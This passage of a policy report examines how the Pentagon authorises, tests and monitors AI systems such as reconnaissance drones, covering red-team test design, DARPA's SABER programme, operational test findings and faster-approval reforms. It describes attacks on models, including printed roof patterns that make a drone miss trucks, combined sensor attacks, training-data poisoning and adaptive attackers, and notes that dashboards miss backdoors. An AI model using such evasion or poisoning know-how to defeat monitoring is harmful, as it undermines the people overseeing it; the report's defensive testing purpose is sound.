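| Monitoring | The security team | The authorising official can withdraw the permission. |

The team first rates the drone for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and these ratings determine its initial security controls. The ratings may need to change later. For example, video of a road might be unclassified, but a list of every rocket launcher the model has found along it might be classified. DoD therefore recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least every time officials renew its authorisation.

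If the drone is too small for one of the controls, such as full monitoring software, the team has to record the omission in the security plan. Meanwhile, the model goes through the Assess Only review. Its developers document its origin, training, components and any changes. The review also includes checks of the code, the suppliers and whether anyone has altered the model's files.

Scanning and hardening can take several rounds. If a scan finds a critical flaw in the library that decodes the drone's video, administrators will replace the library. The new version might reproduce colours slightly differently and cause the model to miss trucks it used to find, so the data scientists have to test the model again. DoD offers its teams scanners made for AI, but these don't replace ordinary scans of the host.

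Some weaknesses will remain. For example, the manufacturer might not be able to fix a flaw in the drone's radio until spring. The system owner records the flaw in a "plan of action and milestones", a list of open weaknesses with a date for fixing each one. The authorising official can then refuse permission or accept the risk in writing. If the team has skipped steps or has too little evidence, DoD allows only a limited authorisation with conditions.

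DoD does not hold authorising officials responsible for a model's performance, though it wants them to consider performance figures when making their decisions. This leaves nobody clearly responsible for evasion attacks. If a printed sheet on a truck's roof makes a model overlook the truck, the failure looks like a performance problem, and no vulnerability scan will list it. Unless someone tests for such attacks and puts the results in the authorisation file, the official may approve the system without considering the threat.

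After approval, the security team reviews the controls at least once a year and runs new scans whenever someone adds a model. The team also watches for behaviour that departs from the model's training, and for floods of junk data meant to distort the model's output. When a drone spends days offline, the team has to do much of this from stored logs.

### From an ATLAS entry to a test

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gives testers a common list of attacks to start from. It groups techniques by the attacker's aim, such as gaining access to a model or stealing data. It also has case studies, including the attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot and on Ray servers.

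An entry is too general to test directly. "Evade the model", for example, could mean faint noise in a picture or a tarpaulin over a truck. For the Army's drone, the testers might specify:

- **Attacker:** an enemy unit that has copied the model from a captured drone
- **Attack:** a 2-metre printed sheet on a truck's roof, designed using that copy
- **Conditions:** 40 passes at each of several heights, in sun and under cloud
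- **Comparison:** the same passes with a plain sheet and with no sheet
- **Success:** the drone misses the truck for an entire pass
- **Pass mark:** the highest acceptable miss rate, set before the first flight

The plain sheet shows how much of the effect comes from the pattern. Suppose that at one height the drone misses the truck on 12 of 40 passes with the pattern, 10 with the plain sheet and 2 with no sheet. The pattern adds little, but the Army has learned that almost any sheet would help an enemy hide a truck.

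Other entries need different tests. For model theft, an engineer could spend two weeks trying to copy the weights from one drone. For data poisoning, a red team could slip 250 mislabelled pictures into a copy of the training set and see whether the developers notice. Prompt injection doesn't apply to a model that takes only pictures as input, so the team can record that and skip the test.

ATLAS mostly covers attacks that people have already used or demonstrated. It doesn't show how likely an attack is to work on a particular drone. A team could also claim to have covered an entry after one weak attempt, so the record should include the details of the test as well as the entry's name.

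Common tools would make results easier to compare. The Pentagon's AI office, then called CDAO, described a programme that develops public software and methods for testing AI (CDAO, 2024). If the Army and the Navy ran the same attacks with the same software, a difference in their results would more likely come from the models than from the testers.

### What each kind of test can miss

| Kind of test | What testers do | What it can miss |
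|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Check the file against the required controls | A control that exists on paper but doesn't work |
| Vulnerability scan | Look for known flaws in software and settings | New flaws, and faults in what the model has learned |
| Model robustness test | Give the model altered inputs and count its errors | Break-ins, and kinds of attack that nobody tried |
| Red teaming | Attack the system with a goal, such as stealing the weights | Routes that the team had no time, skill or permission to try |
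| Field trial | Have troops use the system in realistic conditions, often against a mock enemy | Rare failures, because each run is expensive |

Suppose the drone's manufacturer left a debugging connection open by mistake, but the security plan lists it as disabled. The drone passes a compliance review if the assessor only reads the plan. A network scan won't find a connector inside the case, and a robustness test covers only the model's answers. Soldiers in a field trial have no reason to open the drone, but a red team that takes it apart might find the connection in an afternoon.

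A red team is less useful for measuring how often a system fails. In a Pentagon trial of chatbots for military medicine, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The chatbots summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the testers found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases". These are worth investigating, but they can't show how often the chatbots fail unless we also know the number of attempts. The total also includes biases, which may have nothing to do with security.

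Robustness tests measure how often a system fails, but that rate may differ outside the test conditions. DoD (2025) warns in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Developers also change their systems often, so even a recent result may apply to a version no longer in use.

Testers therefore have to choose which parts of a system to examine. The Pentagon's guidebook on cyber testing during development, which CSIAC (2025) outlines, covers mapping all the ways into a system and judging risks by their effect on the mission. For the drone, this might put the update laptop near the top of the list, well above a flaw in the software that prints flight summaries, because one doctored file on the laptop could reach every aircraft.

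### SABER's attempt at realistic attacks

Most experiments on attacking AI models are done in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can often inspect the model. DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown". Its SABER programme aims to build an exemplary AI red team with the skills and tools to test these systems under realistic conditions.

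The main details come from DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The red team will attack two autonomous machines:

- a ground vehicle from DARPA's off-road driving programme, with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses
- a drone with a colour camera and a thermal camera

The red team has to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA will also vary how much the red team knows about its target. If an attack works only when the team has the model's weights, it becomes more urgent to protect the weights on drones that could be captured, but encrypting them won't stop an attack that works without them.

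DARPA plans to form the red team from several groups of winning bidders, so that specialists in hacking can work with specialists in misleading sensors. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, told DARPA that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack. For example, an intruder might switch off the drone's thermal camera so that a pattern only has to fool the colour camera. Separate tests of the software and the model would probably miss such a combined attack.

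ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that SABER is aimed at systems that could be in service within one to three years. DARPA's public documents describe how it will run the tests but give no attack success rates. Even good results would cover only two kinds of machine, so the test methods may be more useful to the armed services than the success rates.

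### What the operational test office has found

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, checks whether equipment works for the troops who will use it. Its findings so far mostly concern ordinary cybersecurity. The Pentagon has a separate manual for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which applies regardless of how it buys them.

In DOT&E's survivability results for fiscal 2025, six of 12 systems (50%) passed, compared with 30% of 132 systems over the previous nine years. This is only weak evidence of progress, because the systems differ from year to year and, if the true pass rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 would pass by chance about 12% of the time.

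DOT&E also rates the tests themselves. Of 26 test campaigns it reviewed that year, it found 16 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. Common problems included unrealistic conditions and networks that were off limits to cyber testers. In ten of its 28 system evaluations, it lacked the data for a full judgement, so a system without a bad result may not have been properly tested.

Its Cyber Assessment Program attacks the networks of commands and services, often during exercises. The programme ran 72 events in fiscal 2025:

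| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Special capabilities and projects | 17 |
| Effects on missions during exercises | 16 |
| Cooperative tests and tabletop exercises | 12 |
| Tests of cyber, electronic and other non-kinetic capabilities | 12 |
| Attempts to get into buildings | 9 |
| Long-running red-team campaigns | 6 |

Only one of the 72 is listed under AI and machine learning. DOT&E was still developing ways to assess AI that year. It held three working groups on the subject and joined an October 2024 event that tested AI attack tools against AI defence tools. It also sent Congress a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. Its annual report gives no success rates for attacks on models.

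The findings on ordinary attacks are still relevant to AI systems. The teams that tried to enter buildings found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an enemy reach the computers inside, which might store a model's weights. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio critically disrupted missions. Drones depend on radio, so they could face the same kind of attack.

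DOT&E also noticed that its red teams were having more trouble getting into networks and staying there. Defences may have improved, or the red teams may have fallen behind real attackers. DOT&E says the teams need more resources. Commands also restricted the red teams to controlled, low-impact effects in exercises, so the results may understate what an enemy could do.

Repeated testing seems to work better than a single examination. DOT&E delivered six cyber assessments of the Joint Fires Network, which helps commanders coordinate strikes, and these let the network's developers fix problems early. In other tests, attackers and defenders worked side by side and repaired weaknesses almost as soon as they found them. Working together helps the systems' owners, but it is a poor test of how they would cope with an enemy who gave them no hints.

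### Too few testers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its government staff from 94 to 46. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide. GAO conducted its audit from January to June 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

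DOT&E had 265 systems on its oversight list in September 2024, according to its *Executive Summary*, and 173 a year later. The staff cuts may not be the reason, because DOT&E reviewed the list in 2025, removed some programmes and merged others. Even with the shorter list, a staff at the new limit would have about 3.8 systems per person, up from about 2.8.

DOT&E's output did not fall at once. It approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025, up from 65, and published 43 reports, down from 47. But that fiscal year ended only four months after the order, so much of the work behind those documents must have been done earlier. The number of documents also doesn't measure how closely anyone examined each system.

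AI makes the shortage worse because testing it requires skills that are already scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more cyber red teams, more trained testers, and expertise in AI-based attack and defence. The office also plans to study which skills the cuts have removed. For example, a small team with one AI specialist might test a drone's radio thoroughly but not test its recognition model until the next year.

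### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose a red team attacks a model 300 times and fails every time. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. It may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts can't establish that.

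An upper limit of 1% is little comfort if the enemy can keep trying. At that rate, an attacker who makes 500 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The table shows how much testing it takes to rule this out.

| Failed attempts in testing | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
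| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Software can attack a chat tool 30,000 times with fairly little effort, but a drone team flying 30 passes a day would need 1,000 days to make as many attempts. DOT&E wants simulated ranges that can include a system's real hardware and software, which would allow far more runs. Testers would still have to fly some passes to check the simulation's accuracy, since roof patterns have often performed differently outdoors.

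Limiting an attacker's attempts can help more than extra testing. If a chat tool locks an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has only an 18% chance of getting through before the lock. This limit depends on detecting the failed attempts, and an attacker with many stolen accounts could start again with another one. It doesn't work for a captured drone, because the enemy can test patterns on it in private.

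#### Why an adaptive attacker does better

The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, but testers often try variations on a few ideas. If the 300 attempts were 30 versions each of ten ideas, and versions of the same idea always failed together, the team would in effect have made only ten attempts, and the upper limit would be 26% instead of 1%.

An enemy also learns from failure. If an attacker's first attempt has a 0.01% chance of success and each failure adds 0.01 percentage points, the 300th attempt has a 3% chance, and the attacker has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Without any learning, the chance of at least one success would be only 3%. Real attackers won't improve this steadily, but 57% of an adaptive attacker's attempts succeeded against one AI model that had resisted 99.9% of a fixed set of attacks,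 though on a different set of tasks.

Repeating the same 300 attacks after fixing a weakness has a similar flaw, because the developers may have blocked only the attacks they saw. A fair retest needs new attacks, preferably from people who know how the fix works.

Test reports should give the number of attempts, how many distinct attack ideas they covered, what the attackers knew and whether they could adapt, because a finding of no successful attacks means little without those details.

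### How could anyone measure consistency?

No official measure shows whether the services' protections are consistent. The five measures below are a proposal based on the evidence so far, and no armed force is known to use them as a set. The figures are invented for two services, each with 40 systems that share data with the other service. A system's score is the proportion of a common set of attacks that it stops.

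| Measure | Definition | Army | Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of connected systems tested since their last major change | 95% | 60% |
| Lowest score | Result of the weakest system tested | 80% | 45% |
| Patch delay | Time until 95% of devices have an urgent fix | 9 days | 30 days |
| Withdrawal time | Time from an order to stop using a model until the last device complies | 2 days | 12 days |
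| Reuse | Share of outside assessments accepted without repeating the tests | 50% | 90% |

Suppose the Navy's tested systems average 92% and the Army's 88%, but one Navy system scored 45% and another 16 have never been tested. The Navy would rank ahead on average, even though an attacker could enter through the weak system or an untested one. Systems on a network that testers were not allowed to access should count as untested.

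A drone that spends three weeks offline will have a long patch delay even if its unit is diligent, so for edge devices it is fairer to record how many reconnect without the fix. Withdrawal time should still include offline devices, because a drone can keep using a faulty model without a network connection.

The Pentagon already asks its teams related questions. DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks whether they have a process for stopping a system or returning to an earlier version, and CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asks whether they run regular security audits and stress tests. Neither question covers how quickly a team can withdraw a model, so a team that needs 12 days could truthfully answer yes to both.

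A high reuse figure is the hardest to interpret, since the Navy might accept 90% of outside assessments because they are good or because nobody reads them. DoD expects an organisation to check that the evidence fits its own use before relying on it. A Navy team could also repeat a random tenth of the tests it accepted. If the results often differed, the Navy would have reason to accept fewer outside assessments.

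Any common set of test attacks will also lose value as developers learn to pass it. Testers could keep some attacks secret and replace part of the set each year. They would have to agree on the changes across services, which they could do through the Department of War's cyber testing group. The department says the group holds online sessions led by the services every month and meets in person twice a year. The full results would need to stay secret, because an enemy could use the lowest scores to choose which systems to attack first.

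Withdrawal time would be the easiest to start measuring. Headquarters could send a harmless practice order to every drone that runs a given model and count the confirmations each day. It would then know which units to telephone in a real emergency.

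## Does faster approval weaken security?

Pentagon leaders think the process of testing and signing off a system for authorisation takes too long. Whether speeding it up weakens security depends on what they cut. Reducing the time a file waits in an inbox does not make a system less secure, but cutting a week of red-team attacks could leave a serious flaw undiscovered.

### The case for speed

Supporters of faster approval argue that a slow process is itself a security risk. An assessor certifies a system as it was on one day, but administrators then change its settings and researchers discover new flaws. If a team checks a system once a year and a fault appears at a random time, the fault goes unnoticed for six months on average. When it announced a new process, the Department of War (2025) blamed "static checklists and manual processes" for leaving systems vulnerable and delaying secure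 equipment.

Slow approval also leaves troops with old tools. Anthropic, for example, replaced its September 2026 model in November, so a customer with a six-month approval process would receive a model that was already out of date. Hegseth made this argument in the Department of War's AI strategy memo (2026), dated 9 January. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and ordered several changes:

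- The AI office must arrange deliveries so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This is a primary criterion for choosing future models.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- The AI office must work with the chief information officer to speed up reciprocity for authorisations.

The 30-day target is for being able to deploy a model. Hegseth did not order anyone to deploy every new release or say which tests have to fit into the 30 days. The board cannot cancel the AI security policy that Congress ordered, but it may be able to waive the many Pentagon security rules that come from memos and instructions. The memo does not require the board to set an expiry date for a waiver or to warn the owners of connected systems.

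Hegseth wants monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI and wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The memo sets no comparable measure for security. A manager who delayed a release by two weeks to fix a flaw would look slower, and none of the required figures would show the benefit.

### When waiting is the bigger risk

The case for speed is much stronger for urgent fixes than for optional upgrades. Suppose a full review takes 30 days and misses a harmful fault in new software 1% of the time, while an automated test takes three days and misses one 5% of the time. Until the new software arrives, an enemy has some chance each day of exploiting the old version. The table shows the chance of harm from either a missed fault or an attack on the old version.

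| New software | Daily risk from the old version | 30-day review | 3-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent fix for a known flaw | 0.5% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Optional upgrade | 0.02% | 1.6% | 5.1% |

A single deadline for everything is a bad idea because the main source of risk varies. In these invented figures, most of the risk comes from waiting in the case of the urgent fix, and from the weaker test in the case of the upgrade.

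A new language model can be more or less secure than the one it replaces. GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so keeping the older model during six months of approval paperwork would have left its users easier to attack. Another new model might be worse, and only testing would reveal that.

The 30-day target makes more sense for GenAI.mil than for a drone. Software can attack a chat tool tens of thousands of times in 30 days, but a team flying 30 passes a day would manage only 900 and have no time left to fix and retest anything.

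### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The Pentagon's main attempt to speed up approval without giving up checks is the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which it announced on 24 September 2025. An official Department of Defense diagram, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches each of the construct's five phases to steps in the older process.

| Phase | What happens | Older steps |
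|---|---|---|
| Design | The system's owners and engineers choose its security requirements. | Prepare, categorise, select |
| Build | Engineers put the requirements into practice. | Implement |
| Test | Testers check the system, with simulated break-ins if it is high-risk. | Assess |
| Onboard | Network defenders review the risk and connect the system to continuous monitoring. | Authorise |
| Operations | Dashboards and alerts show problems, and a watch officer can disconnect the system. | Monitor |

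The order of work has hardly changed, and the older process also ended with monitoring. The main difference is that software now gathers much of the evidence continuously. This allows continuous authorisation, in which a system keeps its permission as long as monitoring shows that its risk is acceptable. Under the older approach, the system's owner periodically had to assemble a new file.

The Construct also has ten guiding principles, or "tenets", and those on monitoring, inheritance and reciprocity could make protection more consistent. If the Army and the Navy send the same kinds of data to their dashboards, each can see whether the other has installed an urgent fix. Inheritance lets both use one well-run login service, and reciprocity lets the Navy use the Army's test results for a shared model.

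Defenders can also connect a system partially, isolating it, adding sensors and reviewing the risk further. This gives them an option between full connection and refusal when another service's feed falls below the minimum standard.

The approach works less well for edge devices. The diagram covers systems connected to the Pentagon's network, so an offline drone's permission would still have to depend on checks before take-off and after its return.

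It is unclear how far the Pentagon had put the Construct into practice by late 2026. The Department of War announced the Construct's "implementation" but did not give a timetable or say how many systems it would convert. The Army's command system can now quarantine a suspicious application automatically, which is the kind of response the Construct calls for. For weapons, near real-time monitoring was still a trial in 2026. These examples suggest uneven progress, but they do not show how many systems have continuous authorisation.

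### The suspension of contractor certification

The Pentagon has gone further with its suppliers by suspending a check before it has a replacement. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to verify that contractors protect sensitive information. It has three levels, as GAO explains:

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
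| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

Under Phase II, companies would have needed an outside assessment to win many level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later stages. In the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), officials said the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of the defence industry and would delay equipment for troops.

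Estimates of that cost vary widely. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* reports that the Pentagon, in its rule, estimated that an outside assessment would cost $104,670 to $117,768 and that about 76,000 businesses would need one. That comes to about $8 billion to $9 billion every three years. The federal Small Business Administration estimates that certification can cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The higher figure may include the cost of meeting the security requirements as well as the cost of proving compliance. If so, companies will still have to pay to meet the requirements during the suspension, because the requirements still apply.

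There may also have been too few assessors. Checking 76,000 companies every three years means about 100 assessments every working day. GAO found in March that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme.

The suspension also affects contracts already in force. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, told contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside and government certification at the next option period or administrative change, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Companies must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government will still inspect some of them.

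#### Is an outside check worth its cost?

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, argues that passing an assessment does not make a company secure. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that she wants to replace "point-in-time assessments" with continuous ones. She has a good point about certificates that last three years. If a company's protections fail at a random time between assessments, an outside assessor would find out an average of 18 months later. But a self-assessment also describes one moment, and the company has a financial reason to rate itself well. Until continuous checks exist, the suspension removes the independent assessor without solving the problem she describes.

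Davies also complains that CMMC protects data but does nothing to make production lines resilient. This matters for AI because an attacker who tampered with the line that makes drone computers could corrupt every drone that uses them without stealing any data. The complaint supports adding a check on factories, but it doesn't justify dropping the check on data.

The best evidence for outside checks is the inspector general's 2019 finding that contractors applied the rules inconsistently when nobody verified their compliance. Companies must now confirm their compliance every year, which may make some more careful. But a company that labels training images for a drone could still report full compliance while keeping them on a poorly protected server. The suspension also weakens the foundation for the AI security framework under section 1513, which is meant to build on schemes like this one.

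Some people who know the scheme well oppose loosening it. Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Katie Arrington was acting chief information officer when the Pentagon announced the Construct, so she evidently sees no conflict between faster approval and outside checks. The Cyber AB accredits the assessors, so its own role depends on assessment by private companies. It defends that system but supports cutting duplicate paperwork.

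#### The state of the review

A Pentagon task force reviewing CMMC had 60 days to recommend changes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that it includes acquisition, intelligence and legal officials, the Small Business Administration and the White House, but that Davies would not name its members or give its size. Among other things, the task force asked companies how the Pentagon could give them credit for the commercial security tools they already use. Such credit could lower costs, but owning a good tool does not prove that a company has set it up properly.

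On 9 September, two days before the 60 days ended, staff were still reading more than 1,100 responses. Davies said over half supported the pause. That is useful evidence about the burden on companies but little evidence about security, because many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments.

Harper reports an industry complaint that Pentagon offices mark controlled information inconsistently. If an Army office marks a set of drone pictures as controlled and a Navy office leaves similar pictures unmarked, a supplier to both may protect only the Army's set. Clearer marking would improve security and save companies money.

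By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In December a Florida assessment company sued the Pentagon, claiming that the pause on checks had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026). The company has an obvious commercial interest, and a court could find the pause unlawful without deciding whether the assessments improved security.

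### Rules for AI-written software

The Pentagon's instruction on AI-assisted software, in force since 8 September 2026, speeds up coding but keeps the checks. It treats code from an AI model as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. A person has to approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety, and developers remain accountable for the result, as Harper explains.

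Teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test the software. If researchers later discover that a model writes insecure code in some circumstances, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek's R1, the services could use these records to find the affected programs. Staff may not put non-public code into AI tools the Pentagon has not approved, since this could give the code to an outside company.

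The instruction could be hard to follow because AI can write code much faster than people can review it. Suppose a team used to write 2,000 lines a week and its reviewer checks 200 lines an hour, so the review took ten hours. If AI raises the team's output to 10,000 lines a week, the review takes 50 hours, and the team has to find more reviewers, slow down or skim the code. Automated scanners can do some of the review, but they may miss a mistake that only someone who knows the mission would recognise.

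Teams also have to decide which functions are critical. A change to a drone's video decoder, for example, might look harmless but affect its recognition model. Each organisation sets its own risk requirements for each use of AI, so the Army might send that change to a human approver while the Navy does not. The instruction also encourages the whole department to reuse software, which would let one such mistake reach both services.

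### The critics' case

#### Does rapid adoption make people careless?

Cody (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* that convenience wears down security habits. Each new AI tool brings more logins, stored files and connections to defend. Cody cites research in which people often revealed more to a chatbot than to another person, and notes that players of the video game War Thunder have repeatedly posted restricted military documents online to win arguments. Cody doubts that training can prevent such behaviour across millions of conversations. If only one in 10,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users pasted forbidden material into the system each year, there would be 170 such leaks a year.

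Supporters of the portal can reply that staff without an approved chatbot might use a public one, which would be worse. Cody concedes that the rollout has not caused a catastrophic breach so far. The argument is also more about the number of users than the speed of approval, since people could grow just as careless with a chatbot that took three years to approve. Speed matters if the portal opens before anyone has limited what its agents can read. The Pentagon could reduce that danger by approving a tool quickly for a few thousand people, then adding more users as the limits prove effective.

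#### Can a dashboard see what a model has learned?

Automated monitoring is good at finding a missing patch or a strange login, but like a vulnerability scan, it reveals little about what a model has learned.

Engineers can add tests of the model to the dashboard. Suppose software tests a recognition model on 1,000 new labelled pictures every day, and the model usually gets 90% right. Chance alone would typically move the score by about one percentage point, so a fall to 85% would be a clear warning. These tests would catch drift and many faulty updates, but they would miss a backdoor or an evasion pattern unless the pictures happened to include the trigger or pattern.

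The critics are therefore right that continuous authorisation based only on infrastructure data would give false confidence. But a yearly review that didn't include attacks on the model would miss the same faults. The remedy is to make red-team tests of the model a condition of keeping the authorisation, and to repeat them after each major change.

#### Does reciprocity spread mistakes?

If ten organisations rely on one assessment, a flaw that the assessor misses reaches all ten. Suppose an assessor overlooks a serious flaw 10% of the time and each assessment takes four weeks of work. If assessors worked independently and shared their results, ten assessments would almost certainly find the flaw but would take 40 weeks of work. Two would take eight weeks and miss it only 1% of the time.

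Real assessors are less independent than that because they often use the same checklist. The second team should use different methods, such as attacking the system after the first team has reviewed its file. A second assessment is most worthwhile for a system that feeds many others. For a small office tool, one assessment is probably enough, and the time saved could go to testing something more important.

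Reciprocity can also spread corrections. If every user of a shared assessment is on record, the assessor can warn all ten organisations on the day someone finds the mistake. A record of who depends on a system would be just as useful when its owner gets a waiver.

### What data would decide the question?

Neither Hegseth's memo nor the announcement of the Construct reports how long approvals used to take or how many attacks succeeded because of delays. The operational testers' results for fiscal 2025 cannot show the Construct's effect, because that year ended six days after the announcement. The Army's experience with its command system supports both sides, since the Army fixed most of the flaws within weeks but one of its officials blamed the lack of oversight on a rush.

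Better evidence would come from comparing faster and slower routes on the same measures:

| Measure | Result that favours speed | Result that favours the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding a flaw to installing the fix | Much shorter on the fast route | Similar, because approval was not causing the delay |
| Systems with a serious flaw found within 90 days of approval | Similar on both routes | More on the fast route |
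| Incidents in systems with waivers | No more common than elsewhere | More common |
| Contractors' own scores compared with government inspections | Close | Companies score themselves much higher |

The same red team should examine systems from both routes, because better monitoring could otherwise make the fast route look worse by finding more flaws. Officials should also avoid sending all the easy systems down the fast route, which they could do by assigning systems of similar risk by lottery. They would need about 200 systems on each route to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share with a serious flaw, which is feasible for office software but not for aircraft types.

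The comparison for contractors could start immediately, because the government is still inspecting some companies during the suspension. If it inspected 400 randomly chosen self-assessed companies, it could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that had overstated their security.
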